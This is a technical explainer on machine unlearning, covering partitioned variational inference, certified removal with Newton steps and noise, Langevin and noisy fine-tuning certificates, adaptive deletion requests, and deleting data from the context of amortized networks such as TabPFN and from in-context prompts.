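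In a flexible network, the optimiser can also find weights that give the deleted data a likelihood close to zero, which makes −log p(deleted | θ) very large. Rawat and colleagues consider such a result too aggressive and suggest making the predictions on the deleted data as uncertain as possible instead. That would stop the term from growing without bound, but it would not match retraining, because a network retrained without one photograph of a cat should still be fairly sure that the photograph shows a cat.

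### Removing the stored factor

These failures all occur because training multiplies in an approximation of the observation's likelihood, while deletion divides by the exact likelihood. An alternative is to keep the approximation used in training and divide by that.

*Partitioned variational inference* makes this possible. It splits the data into parts and writes the approximate posterior as a product of the prior and one stored factor for each part:

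q(θ) ∝ p(θ) × t₁(θ) × t₂(θ) × … × t_K(θ)

To update part k, the method goes through three steps:

1. Divide q by the current factor t_k.
2. Multiply by the exact likelihood of part k and find the simple distribution closest to the result, which becomes the new q.
3. Divide the new q by the quotient from step 1 and store the result as the new t_k.

*Bayesian Variational Federated Learning and Unlearning in Decentralized Networks* (Gong, Simeone and Kang, 2021) applies this to federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. If one party wants to leave, it divides its factor out of the shared posterior. With normal distributions, it subtracts the factor's stored precision and linear term, as in a conjugate model.

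In the two-weight regression, each of the three stored factors has a precision of 1 for each weight. Removing all three returns the prior exactly, so the eigenvalue of −2 does not arise, but removing only one leaves a residue.

Each factor fixes the other weight at its current mean. Each outcome is the sum of the two weights plus noise, so if the other weight has a mean of 2, an outcome of y gives a factor centred on y − 2. The outcomes 2, 2 and 10 therefore give factors centred on 0, 0 and 8. Averaging these with the prior's mean of 0 gives (0 + 0 + 0 + 8) / 4 = 2, as it should.

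Removing the factor for the 10 leaves an average of (0 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0, but retraining on the two outcomes of 2 gives 0.8. The retained factors are centred on 0 only because the method computed them when the other weight's mean was 2, which was partly due to the 10. After retraining, the other weight's mean is 0.8 and the retained factors are centred on 1.2.

This residue can reveal the deleted data. Someone who knows the model and the two retained outcomes could infer from a stored factor centred on 0 that the old mean was 2, and then work out that the deleted outcome was 10.

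The fix is to refresh the retained factors by repeating the three steps for each. The first refresh moves both means from 0 to 0.5. The next ones move them to 0.875, 0.781 and 0.805, and the means eventually settle at 0.8. The table compares the methods for deleting the 10, and its last column gives the KL divergence from the retrained mean-field posterior.

| Method | Mean of each weight | KL from retraining |
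|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 2 | 4.36 |
| Divide out the exact likelihood, then minimise U | −1 | 9.72 |
| Divide out the stored factor | 0 | 1.92 |
| Then refresh both retained factors once | 0.875 | 0.02 |
| Retraining | 0.8 | 0 |

Dividing by the exact likelihood is worse here than leaving the posterior unchanged. Dividing by the stored factor removes more than half of the divergence, and one round of refreshing removes nearly all of the rest. Refreshing requires the retained data, which is less of an obstacle in federated learning because the remaining parties still have their data. The model's owner must also have stored a separate factor for each piece of data that someone may ask to delete. Storing one factor per party takes little memory, but storing one per training example for a large network would take an enormous amount.

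Gong and colleagues tested their method in a network of ten parties that pass the model to one another at random. If every party can reach every other, the model reaches the departing party after about nine steps on average. Retraining takes about 22 steps by their formula, even in a conjugate model, because the model has to visit all nine other parties. In a test with a beta prior and an exponential likelihood, which are not conjugate, the divergence fell to about the level of retraining as soon as the departing party removed its factor.

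That result is encouraging but limited, because both models have only one parameter. A factor in such a model can't depend on the current means of other parameters, and that dependence caused all the residue in the regression. The factor can still depend on where the old posterior was, because the best approximation to a curved likelihood varies with location, but removing one of ten similar parties would not move the posterior far.

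### Later work on image generators

The experiments of 2020 to 2022 used models that could be retrained quickly, except perhaps the flight model. Later work applies the same division to much larger models. *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints* (Panda, M S and colleagues, 2025) applies it to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The method requires access to the images being deleted but not to the other training images.

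They start from the division formula and a mean-field normal approximation over the network's weights, and arrive at a loss with two parts:

loss = −(1 − γ) × (denoising error on the deleted images) + γ × Σ (θ_i − μ_i)² / (2σ_i²)

Here μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of weight i under the approximate posterior from the original training. Minimising the loss makes the model worse at removing noise from the deleted images and discourages large changes to its weights, especially those the original training determined precisely. These two effects correspond to the two parts of the evidence upper bound.

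The bound gives its two parts fixed weights, and γ changes their relative weight. This has the same effect as dividing by a power of the likelihood, so the deletion no longer matches what training added. The forgetting part also isn't guaranteed to reduce the likelihood, because the denoising error comes from a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and that bound can fall when the likelihood doesn't.

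Panda and colleagues used the method to remove whole classes from models trained on three image datasets, including CIFAR-10, and to remove features such as Van Gogh's style from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Their stated aim is to stop the model from producing the undesired images. Under the distinction drawn by Triantafillou and colleagues, this is unlearning a concept, and the division supplies a practical loss function for it. A generator can meet that aim even if its weights are far from any that retraining would have produced.

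## What does certified removal guarantee for a neural network?

Certified removal is approximate removal with a proven limit on how well any test could distinguish the network from one trained without the deleted data. Experiments alone can't establish that limit, because a better test might find a difference that earlier ones missed. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) defines certified removal using mathematics from differential privacy, a standard for publishing results without revealing whether any one record was in the data.

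### The (ε, δ) guarantee

Let E be any set of possible models. A deletion method gives (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every E,

P(deletion gives a model in E) ≤ e^ε × P(retraining gives a model in E) + δ

P(retraining gives a model in E) ≤ e^ε × P(deletion gives a model in E) + δ

This means that no event E is much more or less likely after deletion than after retraining. E can be anything an observer might check, such as whether the model is more than 99% confident about a certain photograph.

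Suppose ε is 1, δ is 0, and an observer is 50% sure that the model once used a certain datum. Anything they see is at most e ≈ 2.718 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, so their odds can rise from 1 to at most 2.718, a probability of 73%. With ε = 0.1 the limit is 52.5%, and with ε = 5 it is 99.3%, which gives almost no protection. This observer sees only the model after deletion. Someone who also kept the earlier model may learn more by comparing the two.

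The δ allows for rare failures, which can be serious. A method that published the deleted record once in every 100,000 deletions, but otherwise deleted perfectly, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

Weights can be close to those from retraining and still show that a deleted example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a linear regression in which one weight is exactly zero unless a certain example was in the data. If deleting that example leaves the weight at 0.001, anyone who inspects the weight can tell that the example was there.

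### The Newton step

Training usually means minimising a total loss, which adds up the loss on each observation and a penalty on large weights. If each loss is minus a log-likelihood and the penalty is minus a log-prior, the minimum w* is the most probable set of weights. The gradients of all the terms cancel at w*. Deleting an observation removes its gradient and upsets this balance, which Guo and colleagues approximately restore as follows:

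1. Compute g, the gradient of the deleted observation's loss at w*.
2. Compute H, the curvature matrix (Hessian) of the remaining terms at w*.
3. Move the weights to w* + H⁻¹g.

In their version the penalty grows with the number of observations, so g also includes the deleted observation's share of the penalty.

In the normal-mean example with observations 2, 3 and 10, the posterior peaks at 3.75, where the loss on the 10 has gradient 3.75 − 10 = −6.25. The prior and the two retained observations each have curvature 1, so H is 3. The step gives 3.75 − 6.25/3 = 1.667, which is the exact answer. The influence function gives 2.19 on the same data because it divides by 4, the curvature with the 10 included.

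The Newton step is another way of dividing out a likelihood. Here the Laplace approximation has mean w* and precision H + h, where h is the curvature of the deleted observation's loss. Near w*, that observation's log-likelihood is approximately a constant minus gᵀ(w − w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀh(w − w*). Dividing this quadratic approximation out of the Laplace posterior leaves

exp( −½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*) + gᵀ(w − w*) )

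which is a normal distribution with precision H and mean w* + H⁻¹g.

This division avoids the earlier failure in the yes/no model, where dividing out the exact likelihood of all eight answers moved the mean to −7.25. Dividing out the quadratic approximations instead returns exactly the prior, because the Laplace approximation contains those factors.

Deleting only four of the eight answers gives a small error. The step moves θ from 2.48 to 1.90, whereas retraining gives 1.97. They differ because the curvature of the loss on the four retained answers changes with θ, but the step uses the curvature at 2.48 throughout.

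### Hiding the leftover gradient

The retained loss has zero gradient at 1.97, but at 1.90 its gradient is −0.046. Guo and colleagues prove that the length of this leftover gradient is at most

4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

where C is the largest gradient of any observation's loss, γ limits how fast the curvature can change, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of observations. In least-squares regression the curvature never changes, so γ is zero and the step is exact.

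In other models, the direction of the leftover gradient may reveal something about the deleted observation. To hide it, Guo and colleagues add a random term bᵀw to the loss during the original training. If a deletion leaves a gradient u, the resulting weights exactly minimize the loss with b − u in place of b. If b and b − u are about equally probable, an observer who does not know b cannot tell an imperfect deletion from a perfect retraining.

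With normal noise, each entry of b needs a standard deviation equal to the bound on the leftover gradient multiplied by √(2 ln(1.5/δ)) / ε. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, this factor is about 4.4. In the yes/no example, even if the bound were as low as the actual leftover gradient, 0.046, the noise would move θ by about 0.3 to hide an error of 0.07.

The owner must choose the noise before anyone requests a deletion, and this choice sets a budget. Each deletion uses part of the budget, and the owner retrains when it runs out. In a test on a million photographs of ten kinds of scene, a budget for more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1 reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. A deletion took about half a second, compared with about two minutes for training. Some records use more of the budget than others. Among handwritten digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s needed the largest updates.

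Models with many parameters may need more than one Newton step. According to *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), the error shrinks as p^(−1/2) after one step and as p^(−3/2) after two, where p is the number of parameters.

In practice, an observer might see more than the proofs cover. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) certifies only the released models and notes that timing, iteration counts and aborted runs would need a separate analysis. With a budget like the one above, for example, an unusually long delay could mean that someone had just deleted an unusual record.

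The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. In *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) check the rounded weights that the owner is about to release. In linear regression, weights that solve the stored equations exactly may be too far from the retrained weights, because rounding errors have built up in the stored sums. The paper's check includes a bound on this error.

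### Why convexity matters

A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a small gradient means the minimum is near. The distance to the minimum is at most the gradient's length divided by the smallest curvature, and Zhao and colleagues use this bound to check released models. In the yes/no example, the prior makes the curvature at least 0.25, so the distance is at most 0.046 / 0.25 = 0.18. The actual distance is 0.07.

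A neural network's loss has many minima, so a small gradient does not show that retraining would have reached the same one. Suppose the loss on the retained data has equally good minima at w = −1 and w = 1, and retraining ends at each half of the time. If the deleted data always led the original training to w = 1, a removal method that follows the gradient will stay there, because the gradient of the retained loss is already zero. Retraining would end at −1 half of the time and this method never does, so no certificate is possible with δ below 0.5, however large ε is.

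The Newton step can also move towards a maximum where the curvature is negative. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a remedy that Zhang and co-authors proposed in 2024, which adds a multiple of the identity matrix to H to make all the curvatures positive. But their certificate requires knowing the smallest curvature at the best possible model, which is seldom known for a real network.

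Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by certifying only the last layer. They train the rest of the network, which extracts features, on public data that nobody will ask to delete, so the last layer, trained on private data, is a linear model with a convex loss. They also classified the photographs of scenes this way.

If there are no public data, the owner can train the feature extractor with differential privacy and add its ε to that of the last layer. With ε around 0.1, this gave 71.2% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy. A differentially private network needs no deletion step, because no single record affects it much, but the noise this requires usually reduces accuracy a lot.

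### Langevin unlearning

Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, do not rely on finding a particular minimum. They add noise throughout training:

new w = w − η × (gradient of the average loss) + √(2ησ²) × (standard normal noise)

Here η is the step size, and if the weights leave a ball of radius R, the algorithm moves them back to the ball's surface. The weights keep changing, but their distribution converges to one that doesn't depend on their initial values. For small steps, this distribution is close to a Gibbs distribution with σ² as the regularisation factor. Training then samples from a kind of posterior, and deletion means running the chain for longer on the retained data.

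Continuing a chain is a familiar method, and Chien and colleagues prove how many steps are enough. They use the Rényi divergence, which is related to the KL divergence and can be converted into ε and δ, to measure the gap from retraining. If the loss is strongly convex (curved by at least some minimum amount everywhere), the bound on the initial gap after deleting S of n observations is proportional to (S/n)². Each further step multiplies this bound by a factor below one.

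In tests with logistic regression, deleting one observation took one step, while retraining took 10,000 steps and reached similar accuracy. Deleting 100 observations at ε = 1 took up to about 2,500 steps, depending on the noise. The comparison probably favours deletion, because retraining deliberately started far from the solution, with weights around 1,000. One of the tests used features from a public network, so it again covered only the network's last layer.

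The theorem also applies to non-convex losses if they are smooth and the distribution satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, a condition that limits how long the chain takes to forget its starting point. But the guaranteed speed depends on a constant that contains

exp( 4(R + ηM)² / (2ησ²) )

where M is the largest gradient. With R = 1, M = 1, η = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, this is about 10⁸⁸⁶⁰, and the guaranteed number of steps grows roughly in proportion. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that the non-convex bound is too loose to use in practice.

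### Certificates for whole networks

Most certificates for non-convex networks now use *noisy fine-tuning*, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, give a version that needs no assumptions about the loss:

1. Shrink the list of weights to length C₀ if it is longer.
2. Compute the gradient on the retained data and shrink it to length C₁ if it is longer.
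3. Take a step of size γ and add normal noise to every weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 T times, then fine-tune on the retained data without noise.

To see why this works, imagine starting once from the original weights and once from retrained weights. The two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart, and each step can add at most 2γC₁ to the gap, whatever the loss looks like. Enough noise will therefore hide the gap. A sufficient variance is

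σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

A second version of the method shrinks the updated weights at every step instead of the gradient.

The certificate compares the result with noisy fine-tuning of a retrained network, an easier standard to meet than retraining. Setting every weight to zero would meet this standard with ε = 0. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, point out that such a guarantee covers indistinguishability but not usefulness.

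Large networks lose accuracy because noise is added to every weight. If each of d weights gets noise with standard deviation σ, the total length of the noise is about σ√d. In a theorem from *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026), σ is about ten times the largest possible error, measured as distance from the retrained solution, when ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. With a million weights, the noise is then about 10,000 times as long as the error it has to hide.

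Koloskova and colleagues tested small networks in full, but only the last layers of a larger one. Dolgova and Stich tested larger networks in full, using both the standard method and their own "block-wise" version.

| Test | Certified weights that had learned from the deleted data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koloskova and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 10% deleted | Whole network of about 20,000 weights | 50% accuracy after 23 passes through the data (retraining: 30) |
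| Koloskova and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Three new layers on a public network, ResNet-18 | 60% accuracy after 32 passes (retraining: 34) |
| Dolgova and Stich, CIFAR-10, standard method | Whole network (ViT-Tiny) | Accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover |
| Dolgova and Stich, CIFAR-10, block-wise, one class deleted | Whole network | 83.4% accuracy in 0.85 minutes (retraining: 86.1% in 46 minutes) |

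Koloskova and colleagues attribute their savings to useful information that remains after noise is added. The settings they report for one CIFAR-10 run cast doubt on this explanation.

In that run, each of the 30 noisy steps halved the weights and added a noise vector of length about 35, while the gradient could move them by at most 0.1. By the end, the original weights directly contributed only about a billionth of their size. The weights were almost pure noise, so the network may have recovered quickly because the noise happened to be a good starting point for training.

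Dolgova and Stich argue more generally that a method meeting the standard certificate can't both reach good accuracy and take fewer steps than the fastest possible retraining. The certificate covers any two starting points, including a random network. If noisy fine-tuning of the original network reached good accuracy in fewer steps than retraining, it would do about as well from random weights, which would make it a faster way to retrain.

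Their version divides the weights into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time, which disturbs the network less at each step. It also replaces C₀ with half the estimated distance between the original and retrained weights, so the proof no longer has to cover random networks. The estimate comes from ten pairs of training runs, and the certificate holds only if the estimate is high enough. The experiments use δ = 10⁻⁵, but ten pairs are too few to show that the distance exceeds the estimate less than once in 100,000 times. If the estimate later proves too low, the owner can recalculate ε for the same run.

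The true ε may be much smaller than the certified one. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) attacks certified methods to find a lower limit on ε. For the version of noisy fine-tuning that shrinks the weights, the lower limit was near zero even when the certificate allowed ε = 100,000. The gap between the lower limit and the certified ε was much smaller for convex losses. Either the certificates for networks are very loose or the attacks are weak, and the audit can't fully determine which.

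### Requests that depend on earlier models

People may ask for deletion because of what a published model reveals about them. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows that such requests can break guarantees that assume the requests were fixed in advance.

Suppose a "model" is one of three records, A, B or C, chosen at random. If the model is the record to be deleted, the owner chooses again at random from the other two. Otherwise the model stays the same. If someone always asks to delete A, the result is B or C with equal probability, as it would be after retraining. But if the requester looks at the model first and asks to delete A only when the model is B, the model after deletion is always B, while retraining would give B only half the time.

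SISA has the same weakness, because it divides the data at random during training and keeps that division. Gupta and colleagues demonstrated a practical attack on it using three image datasets. Methods that use no randomness, or draw it only after the request, are safe. Gupta and colleagues also count the Newton method of Guo and colleagues as safe, but it draws b during training, so the argument doesn't clearly cover it unless the owner adds fresh noise after each request.

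Their general solution is to publish results in a way that is differentially private with respect to the algorithm's random choices, not the data. Deletion requests made in response to those results can then reveal little about the random choices, so a guarantee for requests fixed in advance also holds, in a slightly weaker form, for adaptive requests.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning*, certify the whole sequence of published models, even when each deletion request depends on the earlier ones. Distinguishing their sequence from a retrained one is at least as hard as deciding whether a single number was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with variance 1. If μ is 1 and the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand, an observer guesses correctly at most 69% of the time.

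Each release is a Newton step from the original model plus noise, which can be independent or follow a random walk. With independent noise, an observer can average the releases to cancel some of it, so each release needs more. With random-walk noise, each release keeps the previous noise and adds a little more, which only has to hide the change in the error. If the owner allows up to M deletions, independent noise needs a variance larger than random-walk noise by a factor of order M. The theory assumes a regularised model with a fixed number of parameters, so it suits a last layer better than a whole network.

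Even perfect removal can't stop people from choosing deletions that damage a model. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) chose which images to delete by estimating how much each contributed to accuracy. Deleting these images reduced accuracy clearly more than deleting images at random. A model retrained without them would be just as inaccurate, so the damage does not violate any certificate.

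### What retraining would still learn

Certified removal has the same limit as exact removal because both use a model retrained without the deleted data as their standard. Even when ε = 0, the network keeps whatever it would have learned from the retained data. If the certificate covers only the last layer, the deleted photograph may remain in the public collection that trained the feature extractor. The certificate still holds because the retrained model would use the same extractor.

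## Does dropping an observation from an amortized network's context remove it?

The methods so far fit a model to one dataset and change the fit to delete an observation. An *amortized inference network* is a neural network that takes a whole dataset, called its *context*, as input and outputs a posterior or a prediction. Training happens once, which spreads (amortizes) the computation over every dataset the network later processes. Deleting an observation from the context only requires running the network again without it. The new output is exactly what the network would have produced if the observation had never been in the context, but it can still differ from the retained-data posterior. Rerunning the network also doesn't remove the influence of data that shaped its weights.

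### Training on simulated datasets

*Prior-data fitted networks* (PFNs), which Samuel Müller and co-authors introduced in 2021, learn Bayesian inference from simulations. Luo (2026), in *SelectPFN*, describes the training, which repeats four steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from it.
3. Hide one outcome and let the network predict it from the rest of the dataset.
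4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the hidden outcome.

In the two-coin example, we would pick a coin at random, toss it a few times and hide the last toss. When the visible tosses are two heads, the hidden toss is a head in 71.6% of the simulations, so the average loss is lowest if the network outputs 71.6%. Bayes' rule gives the same predictive probability, although the network never computes a posterior for the coins. In general, the average loss is a constant plus the average KL divergence between the exact prediction and the network's prediction.

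*TabPFN* (2022) applied this method to tables, such as patient records with one row per patient. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), TabPFN was trained on about 130 million simulated datasets.

*TuneTables* (Feuer, Schirrmeister and colleagues, 2024) classifies PFNs as a kind of *neural process*, an older family of networks that often learn from real datasets. For example, Naderiparizi, Chiu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to complete images, including photographs of faces, in *Uncertainty in Neural Processes*. Each image is a separate dataset, and its pixels are the observations. The context is a random subset of the pixels, and the network fills in the rest.

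### Context and weights

An observation can therefore affect a prediction through the context or through the weights. If a hospital runs TabPFN on 500 patient records, those records are only in the context, so dropping one removes its effect on the next prediction. But when a neural process has learned to complete faces from a collection of photographs, each photograph has influenced the weights, and editing the context won't remove that influence.

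The same observation can be in both the network's training data and its context. For example, a language model may have trained on a public dataset that a user later pastes into the prompt. Deleting a row from the prompt doesn't affect whatever the model learned from that row in training.

### Subtracting from an average

A *conditional neural process* is a simple member of the family. One network turns each observation into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The model averages the embeddings, and another network turns the average and a new input into a prediction. If s is the average of n embeddings and h is the embedding of the deleted observation, the new average is

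(n × s − h) / (n − 1)

Suppose three observations have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 2) and (5, 4), which sum to (6, 6) and average (2, 2). Deleting the third gives ((6 − 5)/2, (6 − 4)/2) = (0.5, 1), the average of the other two. This is the same subtraction as for sufficient statistics, except that the totals come from a trained network instead of a formula for the likelihood. The subtraction doesn't require the retained observations.

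Naderiparizi and colleagues got better results from small contexts by taking the largest value in each position instead of the average. In the example, this gives (5, 4). Deleting the third observation then requires the second-largest values, 1 and 2, which the model did not store. But many deletions need no work. If embeddings have length d and there are no ties, at most d observations supply a largest value, and deleting any other observation leaves the output unchanged.

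Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, describe a neural process in which dropping an observation is closer to dividing out its likelihood. For each layer of a Bayesian neural network, a small inference network turns each observation into a normal factor, and the model multiplies these factors into a normal prior over the layer's weights. To delete an observation, we could divide out its factor. The inference network computes each factor from a single observation, so the division doesn't leave the residue it left in partitioned variational inference, where the retained factors had been fitted while the deleted data were present.

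Subtraction from stored sums still works only in the first layer. Later layers use the outputs of earlier ones, and those outputs change once the earlier weights have a new posterior, so the owner must pass the retained data through the later layers again. Rochussen and Fortuin also describe a version in which the inference network processes all the observations together. The retained factors can then depend on the deleted observation, so the owner has to recompute them too.

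### Attention and cached results

TabPFN and most language models are transformers, which combine observations through *attention*. In each layer, attention updates the embedding of every row with a weighted average of information from other rows. In the design that Luo describes, the rows in the context exchange information, while the rows to predict only receive information from the context. Software can therefore process the context once, cache the results and reuse them for later predictions.

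Deleting one row from this cache is not enough to remove the observation. Suppose each embedding is a single number, the context is 2, 3 and 10, and attention gives every row equal weight. The first layer adds the average, 5, to each row, giving 7, 8 and 15. A prediction is then computed from the average of these rows.

| | Cached rows | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | 7, 8, 15 | 10 |
| Delete the third row from the cache | 7, 8 | 7.5 |
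| Run the network again on 2 and 3 | 4.5, 5.5 | 5 |

The shortcut leaves a residue of 2.5. Anyone who has the 2 and the cached 7 can subtract to get the old average, 5. If they also know that there were three observations and that another was 3, they can recover the dropped 10.

The owner therefore has to discard the cache and run the network again. Most language models process text from left to right, so the cached results are still valid for text before the deleted example but not for text after it.

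The same applies to any preparation of the data. A program that rescales each column by its mean and standard deviation has to recalculate both without the deleted row. Feuer and colleagues report that the original TabPFN accepts at most 1,000 rows and 100 columns, so people with larger tables often choose which rows or columns to include. If they used the deleted row to choose, they have to choose again without it.

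### What the rerun reproduces

Completely rerunning the network without the deleted observation gives the same output as if that observation had never been in the context. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) notes that PFNs can be interpreted as "pre-tuned untrained predictors". On this reading, the context is the training data and running the network is the training, so rerunning it without the observation is retraining.

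Matching the retained-data posterior is a stricter standard. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (Melnychuk, Javurek and Feuerriegel, 2026) defines an "idealized" PFN as one whose output equals the exact posterior for every dataset from its prior. Dropping an observation from the context of such a network would remove it exactly. With a real network, the removal is approximate, and usually nobody can calculate the error.

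The design of the network can make this error large. Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads has a uniform prior from 0 to 1. The exact probability of another head is 0.667 after one head, 0.75 after two and 0.99 after a hundred. But a conditional neural process that averages embeddings produces the same average for any number of heads in a row, so it must make the same prediction in all three cases. If it predicts 0.9, deleting one of two heads leaves the prediction at 0.9, while the exact probability falls from 0.75 to 0.667. The network still predicts exactly what it would have if it had never received the deleted head.

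Modern PFNs do much better than this. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) trained a current architecture on a prior simple enough to check with MCMC, running 24 chains per dataset. MCMC still predicted slightly better, and most of the gap came from a small share of inputs.

The gap also depended on the size of the context. A network trained equally often on all sizes did worst on small contexts, and one trained mostly on small contexts did worst on large ones. Deleting many observations could therefore shrink a dataset from a size the network handles well to one it handles badly.

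For the complicated priors of released models, nobody can compute the exact posterior. Hülskamp and colleagues instead trained several networks in the same way on different simulated data and compared them. On real datasets, small versions of the model TabICLv2 disagreed about the most likely class for 7.6% of test points, even at the largest amount of training data. When two networks disagree on the retained data, at least one differs from the retained-data posterior. Averaging several networks improved the predictions at every size tested, so an owner who can train several networks has a simple way to reduce this error.

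These errors add to any caused by a mismatch between the simulated prior and the real problem. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) points out that TabPFN's behaviour depends on how well the two match. Users of a trained network can't change its prior, so deleting an observation can only return the beliefs that this prior would support.

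### A consistency check

If a network's outputs follow Bayes' rule, its output for the retained data should match its full-context output divided by the likelihood of the deleted observation. Some amortized networks output a posterior over the parameters of a known model, and we can do this division directly. PFNs like TabPFN output only predictions, and *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) contrasts them with Bayesian models that define an explicit posterior over functions. There is no θ to divide over, but a similar rule holds for the next outcome:

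p(next | retained) ∝ p(next | all) / p(deleted | retained, next)

It follows from factoring the joint probability of the deleted outcome and the next outcome in both orders. The network can supply every term. To get the divisor, we add each possible next outcome to the retained context in turn and have the network compute the probability of the deleted outcome. The table shows this calculation for the two-coin example, using exact probabilities and deleting the tail from heads, heads, tails.

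| | Next toss heads | Next toss tails |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the full context | 0.652 | 0.348 |
| Probability of the deleted tail, given heads, heads and this next toss | 0.259 | 0.348 |
| Quotient | 2.518 | 1.000 |
| Rescaled to sum to one | 0.716 | 0.284 |
| Prediction from heads, heads alone | 0.716 | 0.284 |

The quotients also give a further check, because their sum should be one over the network's own probability of a tail after two heads.

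The network that predicts a head with probability 0.9 after any run of heads fails. Suppose we delete one of two heads. With both in context, the network gives 0.9 for a head and 0.1 for a tail. We divide each by the probability the network gives the deleted head after the retained head and that next flip, which is 0.9 if the flip is a head and, by symmetry, 0.5 if it is a tail. The quotients are 1 and 0.2, which rescale to 0.833 for a head, but the network predicts 0.9 when its context contains only the retained head.

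A network can pass the check and still make wrong predictions. One that always outputs 50% would pass, because someone certain that a coin is fair would also predict 50% whatever they observed. Failing the check does not show which output is wrong. If the deleted observation has high leverage, the division magnifies errors, so a tiny error in the full-context output may be enough to cause a failure. For this reason, an owner should normally delete an observation by rerunning the network without it, and use the division only as a test.

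The check requires both the deleted and the retained data, so it is best done on simulated or public datasets before anyone asks for a deletion. Published tests have compared networks with other standards. Hülskamp and colleagues used MCMC, and Luo compared a network's probabilities for which variables matter with a posterior calculated by listing every possibility.

The *martingale property* is more closely related. It holds when the average of the updated predictions over every possible value of the next observation, weighted by its probability, equals the current prediction. We can derive it by summing the rule above over all values the deleted observation could have had. Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested the property in large language models in 2024 and found violations, so those models would fail the division check for at least some observations.

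### Real data in the weights

A PFN trained only on simulated data has no real person's record in its weights, which makes erasure requests easier to handle. But Real-TabPFN, a 2025 variant, continues TabPFN's training on real datasets, and TabDPT also trains on real tables. Removing a record's influence from the weights of these models requires retraining or one of the approximate or certified unlearning methods.

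The neural process of Rochussen and Fortuin also learns both its prior and its inference networks from a collection of datasets. Dropping one of those datasets from a later context would not remove its influence on either.

Users can also replace the real rows in the context with artificial ones. TuneTables, the method of Feuer and colleagues, condenses a large table into a short list of artificial rows, which it adjusts until TabPFN predicts the real table well. TabPFN can then use tables with over a million rows, and it predicts about nine times as fast as a version that reads 3,000 real rows. But the artificial rows depend on all the real ones, so an observation can't be removed by dropping a single row. Some versions use artificial and real rows together. Deleting a real row from those would appear to remove it, but it would still influence predictions through the artificial rows. To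 remove a row exactly, the user has to fit the artificial rows again without that row, which is still much less work than retraining TabPFN.

Companies also train language models on tables by writing out each row as text. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026) found in *When Retain Constraints Conflict* that deleting rows from these models is difficult because all the rows share column names and have similar values, so training that preserves the model's behaviour on retained rows can work against forgetting the deleted ones. Their method relaxes the requirement to preserve behaviour for the retained rows that conflict most with the deletion. It came closer to a retrained model in tests on medical and other tables, but it is still approximate.

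### Choosing the examples again

Language models can learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues studied how to delete one of the examples exactly in *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning* (2024). This is difficult because the prompt holds only a few examples, usually selected from a much larger dataset, and an example can affect the selection without appearing in the prompt.

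Suppose each example is a single number, the dataset is 1, 2, 3 and 10, and a program selects the example closest to the average for the prompt. The average is 4, so the program selects the 3. Without the 10, the average would be 2 and the program would select the 2. If someone deletes the 10 from the dataset but leaves the prompt alone because the 10 was never in it, the 10 still affects the prompt, which contains the 3 instead of the 2.

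Exact deletion therefore means selecting the examples as if the deleted one had never existed. With random selection, the owner only has to replace the deleted example if it was in the prompt. Auto Chain-of-Thought, which is more accurate on some tasks, groups similar examples into clusters and selects the one nearest to each cluster's centre, so deleting an example means clustering the whole dataset again.

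The method of Muresanu and colleagues, ERASE, also uses clusters, but rounds their centres to a grid with a randomly chosen offset. After a deletion, it checks whether the rounded centres would have been different:

- If they would be the same, the prompt stays as it is, unless it contained the deleted example. In that case ERASE puts in the next nearest one.
- If they would have changed, it clusters the retained examples again.

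Because the cluster centres are rounded, a deletion rarely changes them. If a deletion moves one coordinate of a centre by 0.001 and the grid spacing is 0.05, as in their experiments, the rounded coordinate changes 2% of the time. In a dataset ten times as large, clustering takes ten times as long, but a deletion is a tenth as likely to require reclustering. The expected computing time for a deletion therefore doesn't depend on the size of the dataset or the language model.

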